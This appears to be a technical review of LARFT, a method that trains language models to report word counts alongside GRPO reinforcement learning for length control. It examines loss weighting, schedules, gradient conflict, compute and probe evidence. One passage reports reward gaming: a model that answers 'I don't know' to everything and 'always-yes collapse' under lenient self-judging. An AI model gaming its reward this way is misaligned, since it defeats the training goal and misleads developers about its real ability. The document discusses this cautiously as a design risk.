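*Beyond Token-level Supervision* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by letting the model write the whole number and then rewarding it with the negative squared error. For a true value of 100, an answer of 101 gets −1 and an answer of 200 gets −10,000. This gave better results than digit penalties, both on tables of data and on predicting measurements of computer code, when applied to models already trained with the ordinary loss. Word counts would need rescaling first, since a 10% error is penalized 10,000 times as much on a 2,000-word text as on a 20-word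 one. The method allows for this by applying a chosen function to both numbers before comparing them, and a logarithm would suit lengths well.

The disadvantage is that the model again learns from one score per attempt instead of being shown the right answer. Zhang, Shan and colleagues say models learn slowly from such a reward, so they combine it with fine-tuning on the correct scores. Their reward squares the agreement between predicted and actual scores. This penalizes small errors more heavily relative to large ones, although their stated aim was to punish large errors more. If every score is off by one point, the reward falls by 0.21, and if every score is off by four, it falls by 0.69, a little over three times as much. Without the squaring, the second drop would be four times the first.

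Developers could also replace the exact count with a length band such as "150 to 199". Each band can be a single token, which makes it simple to use soft labels that give neighbouring bands some of the probability. Bands are reasonable for teaching a rough sense of length. But they treat 150 and 199 as the same answer and 199 and 200 as different ones, so they can't teach the precision needed to write exactly 200 words.

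If the label is an exact count, its format may matter too. In ordinary notation, 15, 150 and 1,500 all begin with a 1, so the first digit the model writes doesn't determine the number's size. *Regression Language Models for Code* (2025) got its best results by treating a number like 72.5 as 725 × 10⁻¹ and writing the sign and power of ten first, then the digits one by one. For word counts, adding leading zeros ("0150") would have much the same effect.

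No published test of LARFT's counting task has included any of these alternatives. A plain number with the ordinary loss is the sensible place to start, provided that developers track the average size of the errors as well as the share of exact answers. If the model keeps making very large errors, they can try a loss that accounts for how far each answer is from the correct count.

### Reports after writing and forecasts before it

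The same counts can also serve as labels for forecast examples, in which the model predicts how long its answer will be. To build one, developers put the request in the prompt without the answer and use the length of the answer the model went on to write as the label.

A forecast can't be exact, because answers to the same request vary in length. Four answers of 120, 150, 210 and 320 words produce four forecast examples with the same prompt but different labels. Even the best single guess, such as 180, is off by 65 words on average. After writing each answer, the model could report its length correctly. Developers should therefore judge forecasts against how much the answers vary, as Merzouk and colleagues did with their probe.

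Forecasting also brings back the copying problem, since the request has to be in the prompt. Requests without a length target avoid this.

The two tasks probably help with different faults. Practice at predicting length could correct a tendency to write consistently too much or too little, while practice at measuring finished texts could help the model stop at the right point.

A forecast requested in a separate prompt is only a prediction, but if the model writes "150 words" and then continues with its answer, the forecast becomes part of the context and can act as a plan. A loss on the answer's tokens would then train the model to write texts of a stated length, as relabelling the instruction does.

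Stopping at the right point depends on the length so far, but neither type of example has the model report that length directly. Developers could cut an answer off at a random word and ask the model for the word count up to that point. A single 1,000-word answer would yield hundreds of such examples, at lengths where the model didn't choose to stop. The model doesn't have to write counts into its answer, since the question comes in a separate prompt.

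### What makes a property suitable

Word count is a convenient property because a program can compute it from the text alone. Verbosity, one of the five attributes in SEE, is similar, but another model has to judge it, and judges can differ a great deal. On one benchmark, GPT-5.4 gave the SEE-trained model's answers an average quality score of 0.79, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave them 0.66 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave them 0.84. A model that learns to predict these scores is partly learning how a particular judge scores answers.

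The property also has to vary from answer to answer. If 95% of a model's answers are polite, it can report "polite" every time and be right 95% of the time without examining them. Word counts vary widely if the requests are varied.

The property should be relevant to what developers want to control. The number of times the letter "e" appears can be computed and varies between outputs, but few users set limits on it, and learning to count it may not improve control of length. Measuring the property should help the model while it writes, as a running word count would help it decide when to finish.

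Finally, the model shouldn't be able to get the right answer by a shortcut. For word count, hiding the request removes the most obvious shortcut, and using outputs of widely varying lengths makes a constant guess inaccurate.

Tone is a poor choice by most of these standards, even though users care about it. No program can measure it directly, and two judges may disagree about whether a letter is friendly or merely polite. Most answers from a given model probably have a similar tone. If the user asks for a cheerful message, the model can report "cheerful" without checking what it wrote. Developers who want to train reports about tone would do better to start with features that a program can count, such as contractions, exclamation marks or uses of "you", although these capture only part of what readers mean by tone.

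## Weighting the report loss against the main objective

Developers also have to decide how strongly to train on the report examples. LARFT adds λ times the report loss to the loss of its reinforcement learning algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Zhang and colleagues set λ to at most 0.01 and lower it to zero during training. Whether that weight is small in practice depends on how GRPO scales its own loss.

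### From rewards to updates

*OR Else* (2026) traces GRPO to DeepSeekMath, a project on mathematical reasoning. Earlier algorithms of this kind train a second network to predict how well an answer should score. GRPO does without it by comparing several answers to the same request. Each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose the target is 200 words and the model writes four answers. Their scores under LARFT's length reward have a mean of 0.7125 and a standard deviation of 0.188.

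| Words written | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.75 | +0.20 |
| 180 | 0.90 | +1.00 |
| 240 | 0.80 | +0.46 |
| 320 | 0.40 | −1.66 |

Training then raises the probability of every token in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers it for a negative one:

GRPO loss = −(1/N) Σ min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A).

The sum runs over all N tokens in the group's answers. A is the advantage of the answer that contains the token, and r is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clipping, which the report loss lacks, limits how far one batch of answers can move the model. If ε is 0.2, a token in a good answer stops contributing once its probability has risen by 20%. The limit matters in LARFT because the model answers 128 prompts at a time and then learns from them in batches of 32, so the later batches contain text from a slightly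 older version of the model.

The 150-word answer again becomes more likely despite being 25% too short, which Zhang and colleagues give as a reason for adding a second signal. However, the report loss doesn't change the advantages and only trains the model separately to count. The misplaced reinforcement is also weak and temporary. The 180-word answer gets five times as much reinforcement, and once the model stops writing 320-word answers, the 150-word answer's advantage becomes negative. It falls to −1.26 if a 210-word answer replaces the 320-word one.

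The argument for a second signal is stronger when every answer in a GRPO group gets the same reward. If the request is for 10 words and all four answers have 20 or more, every reward is zero and so is every advantage. The model learns nothing about length from the reward, but the four word counts are still valid labels for the report loss.

At the other extreme, dividing by the standard deviation exaggerates trivial differences. Answers of 180, 182, 184 and 186 words get advantages from −1.34 to +1.34, about the same spread as in the table. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes this bias for questions that a model answers almost always correctly or almost always wrongly. For length, this means GRPO updates don't automatically shrink as the model approaches its targets.

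### How much a weight of 0.01 is

Comparing the values of the two losses doesn't help choose λ. In the original version of GRPO, which averages each answer's loss over its tokens, the loss is exactly zero before the first update on a batch, because the advantages in a group add up to zero. But the gradient, which determines the update, is not zero.

A better comparison uses the factor by which each formula multiplies a token's contribution. The four answers in the table contain 890 words, or about 1,200 tokens, so a token in an answer with an advantage of 1 has a factor of 1/1,200, or about 0.0008. LARFT adds up the losses on each label's tokens and averages the totals over the texts. With λ at 0.01 and four texts, each label token has a factor of 0.0025, three times as much. GRPO probably still dominates the update, because there are far fewer label tokens, perhaps 12 per text. But the balance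 depends on the lengths in the batch. If the four answers had 4,000 words each, they would contain about 21,000 tokens, and a label token would count for over 50 times as much as a text token.

It also depends on details of the code, so developers can't carry λ over from one implementation to another. For each implementation choice, the table gives the weight that would keep the balance of LARFT's published formulas if a developer changed only that choice. It assumes the group above and labels of 12 tokens.

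| Published formula | Alternative | Equivalent of λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the losses on a label's tokens | Averages them | 0.12 |
| Averages the reports in a group | Adds them | 0.0025 |
| Divides the GRPO loss by N | Doesn't divide it | 12 |
| Standard deviation divides by 4 | Divides by 3 | 0.0087 |

These alternatives are realistic. *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts* (2025), which also combines a supervised loss with reinforcement learning, averages that loss over all the tokens in the batch. *OR Else* points out that advantages depend on how the code computes the standard deviation. *PrAg-PO* (2026) notes that most reinforcement learning libraries divide by the total number of tokens, as LARFT does, instead of averaging each answer separately. That difference shifts weight between short and long answers, so no single change to λ can undo it.

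The sources of the report examples also affect the weighting. If developers fill half the report batch with newspaper articles, the model's own texts get half the weight they had before, even though λ is the same. LARFT's settings also include two terms that its joint formula omits: a penalty of 0.001 for drifting away from the original model, and an entropy term with a coefficient of 0.01, which affects how varied the model's choices remain.

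### Lowering the weight during training

LARFT lowers λ along a cosine curve:

λ(t) = (λ_max / 2) × (1 + cos(πt / T)),

where t is the current training step and T the total number of steps. With a maximum of 0.01, the weight is 0.01 at the start, 0.005 halfway, about 0.0015 at three quarters and 0 at the end. Zhang and colleagues want the model to learn about length first and then concentrate on meeting its targets. Their list of settings adds a linear warm-up over the first 10% of training, which the formula omits. With the warm-up, the weight starts at zero, but its average over the whole run is still half the maximum.

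They tested the weight and the schedule on Qwen2.5-7B. Besides *LIFEBench*, they used LongBench, which measures length control in long texts, and Lenctrl-Bench, which measures the average length error, in words, on short ones.

| Maximum weight | Average weight | LIFEBench length score | LongBench length score | Lenctrl-Bench error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.0025 | 75.67 | 94.58 | 8.45 |
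| 0.01 | 0.005 | 80.57 | 96.75 | 7.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 79.29 | 96.12 | 7.36 |
| No schedule, probably constant 0.01 | 0.01 | 73.44 | 94.22 | 8.80 |

The length reward alone scores 70.94 on *LIFEBench* with this model. The default setting adds 9.6 points, and halving the weight loses about half of that gain. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the schedule matters far more than the size of the weight, but they overstate how robust the method is to that size. It seems to tolerate too much weight better than too little.

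The second claim needs a closer look because a constant weight of 0.01 both doubles the average weight and keeps the report loss active to the end of training. The run with a maximum of 0.05 helps to separate these effects. Its average weight was two and a half times that of the constant run, but it scored almost six points higher, so too much report training overall can't explain the constant run's poor result. The 0.05 schedule stays above 0.01 for roughly the first 70% of training, so if excess weight lowered the constant run's score, it must have done so in the last 30%.

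One possible reason is that the report loss never reaches zero. A model that can narrow a count down to 20 equally likely numbers still has a loss of ln 20, or about 3.0, on each example. The resulting gradients largely cancel out over many examples, but they add noise to every update. The noise could do little harm early in training and more later, when the model is making small corrections to the length of its outputs.

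The evidence for all of this is thin. Zhang and colleagues don't state which constant weight they used in the run without the schedule. It was probably the default of 0.01, but if it was 0.05, the average weight was twice as high as in any other run, and total weight could explain the result after all. They also report only one score per setting, with no repeated runs or error bars. The three benchmarks rank the settings in the same order, but they all test the same four trained models, so their agreement doesn't rule out a lucky or unlucky run.

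A direct test would compare three schedules with the same average weight: a constant 0.005, the cosine schedule falling from 0.01, and the reverse of that schedule, rising to 0.01. If a high report-loss weight late in training is harmful, the rising schedule should do worst. Each schedule would need several runs with different random seeds.

Even if the schedule works, it lowers the weight at the same pace whether or not the model has learned to count. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) adapts the ratio between a supervised loss and a reinforcement learning loss during training, and *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts* also adjusts the weight. For reports, developers could measure the counting error on a fixed set of texts and reduce λ once the error stops falling.

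### Reports first, in turns or throughout

Developers can train on reports first and on the main objective afterwards, instead of adding the losses at every step. Zhang and colleagues tried this for length. It worked better than the length reward alone but worse than mixing the two tasks.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, found the opposite order. They used GRPO to train three sizes of Qwen2.5 both to solve mathematics problems and to judge whether their own solutions were correct. Every run had 1,000 steps. The report-first version spent the first 400 on judging and the other 600 on solving. Another version alternated between phases of each. The table gives the average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

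| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving only | 20.2 | 28.5 | 38.9 |
| Both in every step | 21.1 | 28.5 | 37.2 |
| Judging first | 21.6 | 29.1 | 38.7 |
| Alternating | 22.7 | 29.4 | 40.3 |

Alternating between the two tasks did best at every model size, and mixing both tasks in every step was the worst way to add judging practice. With mixing, the 7B model scored 1.7 points lower on average than it did without judging practice. Most of that drop comes from AIME25, an exam with only 30 problems, where accuracy fell from 18.1% to 9.8%. On the other five benchmarks, the two versions differ by 0.4 points on average.

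These results show that the best arrangement may depend on the task, but not that LARFT should alternate too. Judging a solution is closer to solving a problem than counting words is to writing, and LARFT's mixture has a small weight that fades out. Alternating still requires developers to weight the tasks, since they have to choose how long each phase lasts.

### Making the report a reward

Chen and colleagues also train the reports differently from LARFT. Their model writes a judgement and receives a reward if it is right, whereas LARFT shows the model the correct count and trains it to reproduce that count. For word counts, a reward could use LARFT's length formula with the true count as the target. For a 200-word text, a report of 199 would score 0.995 and a report of 100 would score 0.5. With a reward, the model could also reason before it answers, but it would have to write several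 reports on each text.

Kim, Jang and Yang (2025), in *Verifying Meta-Awareness via Predictive Rewards in Reasoning Models*, reward a model for forecasting properties of its own solutions. For each mathematics problem, the model writes 16 solutions and, in response to a separate prompt, eight forecasts of the solutions' length, their success rate and the concepts they will use. A length forecast gets the full reward if it falls anywhere between the lengths of the shortest and longest correct solutions, so it can be quite imprecise. GRPO standardizes the forecast rewards within their own group, which puts them on the same scale as the solution rewards and removes the problem of comparing two kinds of loss. The number of forecasts per solution then partly sets the weight on forecasting, as λ would.

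Rewarding agreement between a report and an output is risky if the reward also trains the output. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a model that received a reward only when its statement about whether it knew an answer matched its performance. It learned to answer "I don't know" to every question, which made its self-assessment easy and its accuracy almost zero. With a similar reward for length, a model might write only very short texts because they are easy to count. LARFT's report loss does not reward writing such texts, because it treats each text as fixed and trains only the report about it.

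Letting the model's report replace the external measurement would be riskier still. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) explains that a model can then raise its reward by judging its own work more leniently, and calls the result "always-yes collapse". Developers have no reason to take this risk with word counts, since a program can measure the length of every text.

### When the losses pull in different directions

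The gradient of a loss is the direction in which a small change in the parameters increases that loss fastest. Training moves the parameters the opposite way. If g is the gradient of the main loss and h that of the report loss, a small step of size η changes the main loss by approximately

−η (‖g‖² + λ g·h).

The first term is the progress the model would make without reports. The second term adds to that progress when the gradients point partly the same way and reduces it when they point partly in opposite directions. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) calls gradients conflicting when the cosine of the angle between them is negative.

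The effect of a conflict between the report gradient and the main gradient depends on λ, the weight on the report loss. If the report gradient is five times as long as the main gradient and the cosine between them is −0.2, the conflict reduces immediate progress on the main loss by 1% when λ is 0.01 and cancels it completely when λ is 1.

*Self-Supervised Generalisation with Meta Auxiliary Learning* (2019) explains how to interpret the cosine between the two tasks' gradients. At −1 the extra task works against the main one, at 0 it has no effect, and at 1 it teaches nothing new, so the best value should lie between 0 and 1. This interpretation covers only the immediate effect. For example, counting practice could have a cosine of 0 for many steps while the model develops a running count that the length reward later teaches it to use.

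To measure the conflict, developers can take a saved version of the model, compute the gradient of each loss on the same few hundred answers, and calculate the cosine between the two gradients. If they repeat this early, midway and late in training, a cosine that turns negative late would support the idea that LARFT's report loss does harm near the end. Zhang and colleagues plot the reward and the entropy during training but report no gradient measurements. A full gradient for a 7B model takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so using only a few layers may be more practical.

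The measurement also needs a baseline. *Decouple before Integration* (2026) reports a conflict ratio close to 0.5 between supervised fine-tuning and GRPO throughout joint training, and interprets this as a persistent conflict. But two unrelated gradients would also oppose each other about half the time, so the figure could mean that the two tasks are largely unrelated. Conflicts also arise within GRPO. *GUPO* (2026) reviews work on several kinds, including interference between the gradients from good and bad answers. A sensible baseline is therefore the cosine between the GRPO gradients of two random halves of a batch. If the cosine between the report-loss and GRPO gradients is no lower than this baseline, there is little to fix.

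If the conflict is real, the simplest response is to switch off the report loss while the cosine is negative. In *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) studied the cosine as a sign of when an extra loss helps or hurts. They proved that their approach converges to critical points, where the main task's gradient is zero, but performance at such a point can still be poor.

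*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* proposes a method called PCGrad, which removes the conflicting part of each gradient. Developers who care mainly about adherence could apply it to the report gradient alone and leave the main one intact:

h′ = h − (g·h / ‖g‖²) g, if g·h < 0.

The adjusted report gradient is at right angles to the main one, so to a first approximation it no longer slows the main objective. However, *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) questions whether removing the conflicting part is always right. PCGrad in its original form works well only if it processes the tasks in random order, and its convergence proof covers only two tasks with convex losses, whereas neural network losses are not convex.

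Specialized multi-task optimization methods may not be worth the trouble. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin et al., 2022) found that simply adding the losses, along with standard regularization and stabilization techniques, matched or beat complex methods in both supervised and reinforcement learning. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) found that well-chosen fixed weights did as well as the specialized algorithms it tested. Finding good weights usually takes several training runs (*AutoScale*, 2025), but with one report loss there is only one weight, λ, to find. Developers should therefore try four or five values of λ before they consider changing the gradients.

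### The extra computation

Zhang and colleagues estimate that the report loss adds about 1/(G + 1) of GRPO's compute, where G is the number of answers per prompt, or 20% with four answers. But their formula, which counts five texts per prompt instead of four, gives 25%. Both figures are based on one counting example per prompt, while the algorithm builds four.

If a forward pass on one token takes one unit of computation, training on that token takes about three, because the backward pass takes about twice as much as the forward pass. GRPO uses about six units per token: one to generate it, two to compute its probability under the sampling model and the original model, and three to train on it. A counting example requires training on the same text again, which takes another three. By this rough estimate, reports on all four answers add about 50% to the computation, and a report on only one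 of the four adds about 12.5%. Training time should grow by less.

A fair comparison with the length reward alone should allow for this. But more training might not have helped the baseline much. In LARFT's training curves, the two methods improve at a similar rate for about 50 steps, then the run with only the length reward levels off.

Generated reports take more compute than fixed labels. *LaSeR* (Yang, Liu et al., 2025) notes that having a model write a solution and then verify it in response to a second prompt doubles the inference compute per sample. Its method instead reads the model's verdict from the probability the model assigns to one reserved token right after the solution, which takes at most one extra token. The method trains this score with a squared error, multiplied by a balancing weight like λ. This kind of score couldn't give a word count, but it could in principle predict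 the length reward, which is also a number between 0 and 1.

When training a model to report word counts, developers could save almost as much compute by putting the question directly after the answer in the same conversation. The network would then process the answer once for both losses, and the report would add only a few dozen tokens. But this would bring back the risk that the model copies the target.

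Forecasts can save more training time than they add. Kim and colleagues use them to skip problems that the model is predicted to solve always or never, and to cut off solutions that run well past their predicted length. This version reached the accuracy of ordinary GRPO training 1.28 times as fast. Reports on finished text can't save time this way because the model has already generated the text.

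## Whether the report loss improves adherence to length targets

In the published experiment, models trained with LARFT kept to length targets clearly better than models given the same training without the report loss. It is much less certain that they improved because they had learned to count. Zhang and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B.

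The 8,732 training prompts came from about 1.5 million English and Chinese examples with answers by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The researchers removed mathematics, code and tables, and used GPT-4.1 to discard tasks with a fixed form, such as poems and multiple-choice questions. A language model then rewrote each remaining prompt to ask for exactly the length of its existing answer, so every prompt had at least one answer of the requested length. Targets ranged from 10 to 4,000 words. The models practised only exact lengths, not upper or lower limits. Each model trained for three passes through the prompts, or about 205 steps, and wrote about 105,000 answers.

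### The comparison with the length reward alone

The relevant baseline is "RL only", which uses the same reinforcement learning and length reward but no report loss. The table shows the published *LIFEBench* length scores. "Original" means the instruction-tuned model before any length training.

| Model | Original | RL only | LARFT | LARFT minus RL only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.04 | 54.10 | 66.40 | 12.30 |
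| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.84 | 70.94 | 80.57 | 9.63 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.93 | 64.02 | 69.84 | 5.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.93 | 67.39 | 77.52 | 10.13 |
| Mean | 46.19 | 64.11 | 73.58 | 9.47 |

The length reward accounts for about two thirds of the total improvement and the report loss for the rest. Supervised fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's answers lowered the mean score to 32.2. Supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning did better, reaching 66.48 on Llama-3.2-3B, only 3.4 points below LARFT.

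These are not length scores as *LIFEBench* defines them. The benchmark scores every answer separately, with a harsher formula for short texts, and then averages the scores. The scores in the LARFT paper instead follow directly from the average length deviation:

score = 100 × e^(−2 × average deviation).

For example, Qwen2.5-7B with RL only has an average deviation of 17.17%, for which the formula gives exactly the published score, 70.94. The formula reproduces 26 of the 28 scores in the paper's main results to within 0.01. The exceptions are LARFT on Qwen2.5-3B, where it gives 67.09 instead of the published 66.40, and supervised fine-tuning on Llama-3.1-8B. The formula doesn't fit the benchmark's own results. For Qwen2.5-7B, *LIFEBench* reports an average deviation of 36% and a score of 37.3, but the formula would give 48.7. The LARFT paper's appendix adds a third definition, the percentage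 of answers within an acceptable distance of the target.

This doesn't change which method does best, because the formula always gives a higher score to a lower average deviation. But it does mean that LARFT's scores shouldn't be compared with the *LIFEBench* leaderboard, and that the length score and the deviation shouldn't be treated as separate evidence. The size of the gap in points also depends on the formula, so the deviations are easier to interpret. Averaged over the four models, they fall from 38.9% for the original models to 22.5% with RL only and 15.4% with LARFT. On a 200-word request, those percentages would mean missing by 78, 45 and 31 words.

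The evaluation also excludes targets above 4,000 words, so it provides little evidence about the very long texts on which other models fail most badly. Zhang and colleagues say the exclusion removes about 10% of the test set, but two of the benchmark's ten lengths, 4,096 and 8,192, are above the limit.

The abstract's larger figure, an average improvement of 20.92 points over "existing baselines", is measured against the original models. It averages the gains on *LIFEBench* (27.4 points) and LongBench (22.7 points) with the reduction in error on Lenctrl-Bench (12.7 words). The same calculation against the RL-only baseline gives 4.6. Both averages mix points with words, which makes little sense, but the smaller one at least describes the contribution of the report loss.

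The LARFT paper says in one passage that the method uses supervised fine-tuning to bring in expert knowledge, and in another that it learns without expert supervision. The published algorithm has no stage of training on expert answers, but this needs to be checked against the released code. If the tested models did go through such a stage, their advantage over models trained with RL only would not come from the report loss alone.

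### Short texts, long texts and chance

Lenctrl-Bench mostly tests targets below 500 words, and LongBench tests targets of 500 words or more. The table shows what fraction of RL only's error LARFT removed on each benchmark. For LongBench, error means the distance from a perfect score of 100.

| Model | LIFEBench deviation | Lenctrl-Bench (short) | LongBench (long) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35% | 45% | 9% |
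| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 22% | 47% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20% | 9% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36% | −6% | 45% |

LARFT did worse than RL-only training in just one of the twelve comparisons. On short texts, Llama-3.1-8B missed the target length by an average of 6.98 words with LARFT and 6.57 with RL-only training. The 0.41-word difference hardly matters to a user and may be due to chance.

If report training teaches a model to track its text while writing, as hypothesis (b) says, the gains should be largest on long texts. But LARFT lowered the four models' average error by about as much on the long texts in LongBench (22%) as on Lenctrl-Bench (24%). The two larger models did improve a great deal on long texts, while the two 3B models hardly improved. This would fit Wu and colleagues' finding that larger models do more computation in advance for later tokens, but with only four models it could also be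 a coincidence.

The LongBench figures are also rough because the benchmark's length score is lenient. A text that is 25% too long still gets 92, and the score reaches zero only at four times the requested length or a third of it. A breakdown of the *LIFEBench* deviations by target length would be a better test, but the published results don't include one.

The main results also have no repeated runs or error bars, so they don't show how much scores vary between training runs. The twelve comparisons come from only four pairs of trained models, and if the report loss had no effect, LARFT would still do better on all four models one time in sixteen. Gaps of 6 to 12 points look too large for chance alone, but it is hard to be sure without repeated runs.

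The weight ablation on Qwen2.5-7B provides some further support, because all four settings beat the RL-only baseline on all three benchmarks. The smallest lead on *LIFEBench* was 2.5 points. But the 9.6-point lead in the main results comes from the best of these settings, which the researchers apparently chose using the same benchmarks they report. They describe no similar search for the baseline. Averaging the lead across the four settings gives a less favourable estimate of 6.3 points.

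### Training on reports alone

The most informative experiment separates the effect of counting practice from the effect of the length reward. Zhang and colleagues first trained models only to report word counts, then tested how well the models followed length instructions, and then trained them with the length reward.

Training on counting alone barely changed adherence to length targets. Qwen2.5-3B's length score rose from 46.0 to 46.8, and Llama-3.2-3B's fell from 40.9 to 40.7. The other Qwen model also improved slightly, and the other Llama model also got slightly worse. But after reinforcement learning, models that had first trained on counting scored 3.93 points higher on average than models that had not. LARFT, which trains counting and meeting length targets together, scored another 2.95 points higher.

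Zhang and colleagues call the first result a gap between cognition and action, meaning that the models had learned more about length but didn't use it. This assumes that the models had learned to count. The experiment includes no table of counting accuracy after training, either for these models or for LARFT. If their counts had hardly improved, the unchanged adherence wouldn't show whether counting helps with control. The later gain from reinforcement learning suggests that the practice changed the models in some way, but it may not have improved their counting.

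If the models did learn to count, the result rules out the strongest version of hypothesis (b), in which counting practice produces a running count that immediately helps the model stop at the right word. It is also some evidence against the simplest reading of Xiao and colleagues, who trace poor adherence to inaccurate measurement of length, because better measurement was not enough to improve adherence.

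A weaker version of (b) remains possible. Counting practice may give the model a running count that doesn't affect when it stops. For example, the model might track that it has reached the 180th word of a 200-word summary but not begin its last sentence. The length reward could then teach it to use the count. The RL-only model has to learn both the count and how to use it from one score per answer, which might explain why it ends up behind.

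Hypothesis (a), that the model only learns to measure finished text, correctly predicts that counting practice alone changes little. However, it does not obviously explain why the practice would help later reinforcement learning. The 3.93-point gain is therefore evidence against (a) as a complete explanation, provided the gain came from counting and not from some other effect of the extra training.

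Joint training may have done better for several reasons. Zhang and colleagues propose that the model's sense of length deteriorates during reinforcement learning and that LARFT maintains it. They could test this by measuring counting accuracy before and after the reinforcement learning stage. The final scores can't confirm it, because the two methods differ in more than timing, and any of these differences could account for the 2.95-point gap. The researchers describe applying the counting task to their datasets, so the report-first models appear to have counted words in DeepSeek-R1's answers, while LARFT's models count words in their own. The report-first models also trained on the report loss alone, whereas LARFT gives it a weight of at most 0.01 alongside the main objective.

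The reported gains also don't add up to the gap in the main results. The report-first models gained 3.93 points over RL only, and LARFT scored another 2.95 points higher, for a total of 6.88, but the main results show a gap of 9.47. The quoted scores for the original models match in both places, so the benchmark appears to be the same, and the text doesn't explain the missing 2.59 points. Assuming the main results are correct, the report-first models scored about 68.0 if the 3.93 is right, or about 70.6 if the 2.95 is right. Counting practice before reinforcement learning would therefore have achieved between 41% and 69% of LARFT's advantage over RL only.

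If those models did practise on DeepSeek-R1's text, even the lower figure would mean that a model can get a good part of the benefit without counting its own words. Developers could then prepare all the counting examples before training instead of building new ones at every step.

In the experiment, training the models to write DeepSeek-R1's answers lowered their mean length score by 14 points, but training them to count words left their scores almost unchanged. Training models to count words, with the loss computed only on the label, therefore seems fairly unlikely to harm length control.

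### Why the probes don't settle the matter

Zhang and colleagues also looked for length information in the activations of three versions of Qwen2.5-7B: the original model, one trained with RL only, and one trained with LARFT. Each version answered 100 *LIFEBench* prompts in English or Chinese, with length targets from 128 to 512 words. They then trained linear probes to predict the actual length of each answer from the activations at either its first or last token. They trained each probe on four fifths of the answers and tested it on the rest, rotating the groups so that every answer was used for testing.

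At the first token, the length predictions were nearly useless in the early layers and improved sharply around the tenth of the model's 28 layers. LARFT had the highest correlation between predicted and actual length. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as better planning.

However, the prompt contains the requested length, so a probe that only reads "256" from the model's activations will predict the actual length well if the model follows length instructions well. LARFT's models follow them better, so the correlation between predicted and actual length would rise even if the activations contained no more information about the coming answer.

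A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that a third of the requests are for 128 words, a third for 256 and a third for 512, and that the probe recovers the target perfectly but knows nothing else. If the model's misses vary independently of the target with a standard deviation of s words, the correlation is

r = 160 / √(160² + s²),

where 160 is the standard deviation of the targets. If s is 100, r is 0.85. If better adherence reduces s to 50, r rises to 0.95. The probe and its knowledge are the same in both cases.

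Correlation also does not detect consistent errors. A model that always wrote 20% less than requested would score a correlation of 1 on this probe, even though every answer would be too short.

Researchers could avoid the problem by training the probe to predict the actual length minus the requested length. If the probe could tell from the activations at the first token that a 200-word request would lead to a 170-word answer, those activations would contain information about the model's plan that isn't in the instruction. Researchers could also compare answers to requests with the same target.

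Prompts that don't mention length can also indicate how long the answer will be. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, trained separate models to estimate how many tokens another model would write. They compared estimates made before the first word with a typical length calculated from 64 sampled answers to each prompt. The largest estimator, with 32 billion parameters, was off by 9.8% on mathematics, 14.9% on code and 17.1% on general instructions. It used only the prompt and what it had learned from earlier answers, without access to the writing model's activations. A successful probe at the first token is therefore weak evidence that the writing model has planned a length, unless the probe beats a predictor given the same prompt.

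The last-token probe predicted length well from the second layer onwards, and LARFT again led overall. But by the last token, the network may encode its position in the whole sequence, which grows with the length of the answer, so a high correlation could arise without the network counting words. The probe could also still use the target from the prompt.

Zhang and colleagues describe this early signal as a fundamental feature of the network. If the original model also has it, that fits poorly with their diagnosis that poor control comes from an intrinsic deficit in length cognition. The network would already contain the information, as in the counting failures that Ait Hou and colleagues studied, and the remaining problem would be using it. Neither of LARFT's probes covers the middle of an answer, where a running count would matter most.

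### Whether the reports simply keep the model exploring

Another explanation for LARFT's advantage involves entropy rather than counting. A model's entropy measures how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens. Reinforcement learning tends to lower entropy because it keeps raising the probability of whatever scored well. If entropy falls too far, the four answers to a prompt become nearly the same, so training can't reinforce a different length that would have scored better.

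Zhang and colleagues report that entropy collapsed quickly with RL only and stayed higher with LARFT, which they present as a benefit of their method. An unrelated extra task or a larger entropy bonus might therefore have produced much of the same gain by keeping the answers varied.

The quality of the long texts gives this explanation some support. On LongBench, DeepSeek-V3 rated the answers for relevance, accuracy, coherence and three other qualities. The LARFT models scored higher than the RL-only models in all four comparisons, by 3.5 to 6.6 points, averaging 68.2 against 63.1. The original models averaged 64.7. Counting words seems unlikely to make a text more relevant or coherent, but if the RL-only models had narrowed to a small range of phrasings, their writing might well have suffered. Zhang and colleagues don't make this connection and describe the differences in quality as insignificant.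 On Lenctrl-Bench, which measures quality by overlap with a reference text, LARFT scored slightly lower than RL only on three of the four models.

The report-first models had no report loss during reinforcement learning and still beat RL only, which entropy doesn't easily explain. Counting practice may have changed their entropy beforehand, but the paper gives no figures for this. The researchers also say that LARFT's entropy advantage held across different weights, yet the length scores of those runs varied by several points. Entropy therefore can't explain all of the results, although it could account for part of the 9.47 points. Checking this requires control runs that the published experiment lacks.

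### Effects on other abilities

The abstract describes a marginal average decline of 1.45 points on four tests of general ability: MMLU (knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics), IFEval (following checkable instructions) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The average is correct, but it combines a small gain for Qwen2.5-7B with a substantial loss for Llama-3.1-8B.

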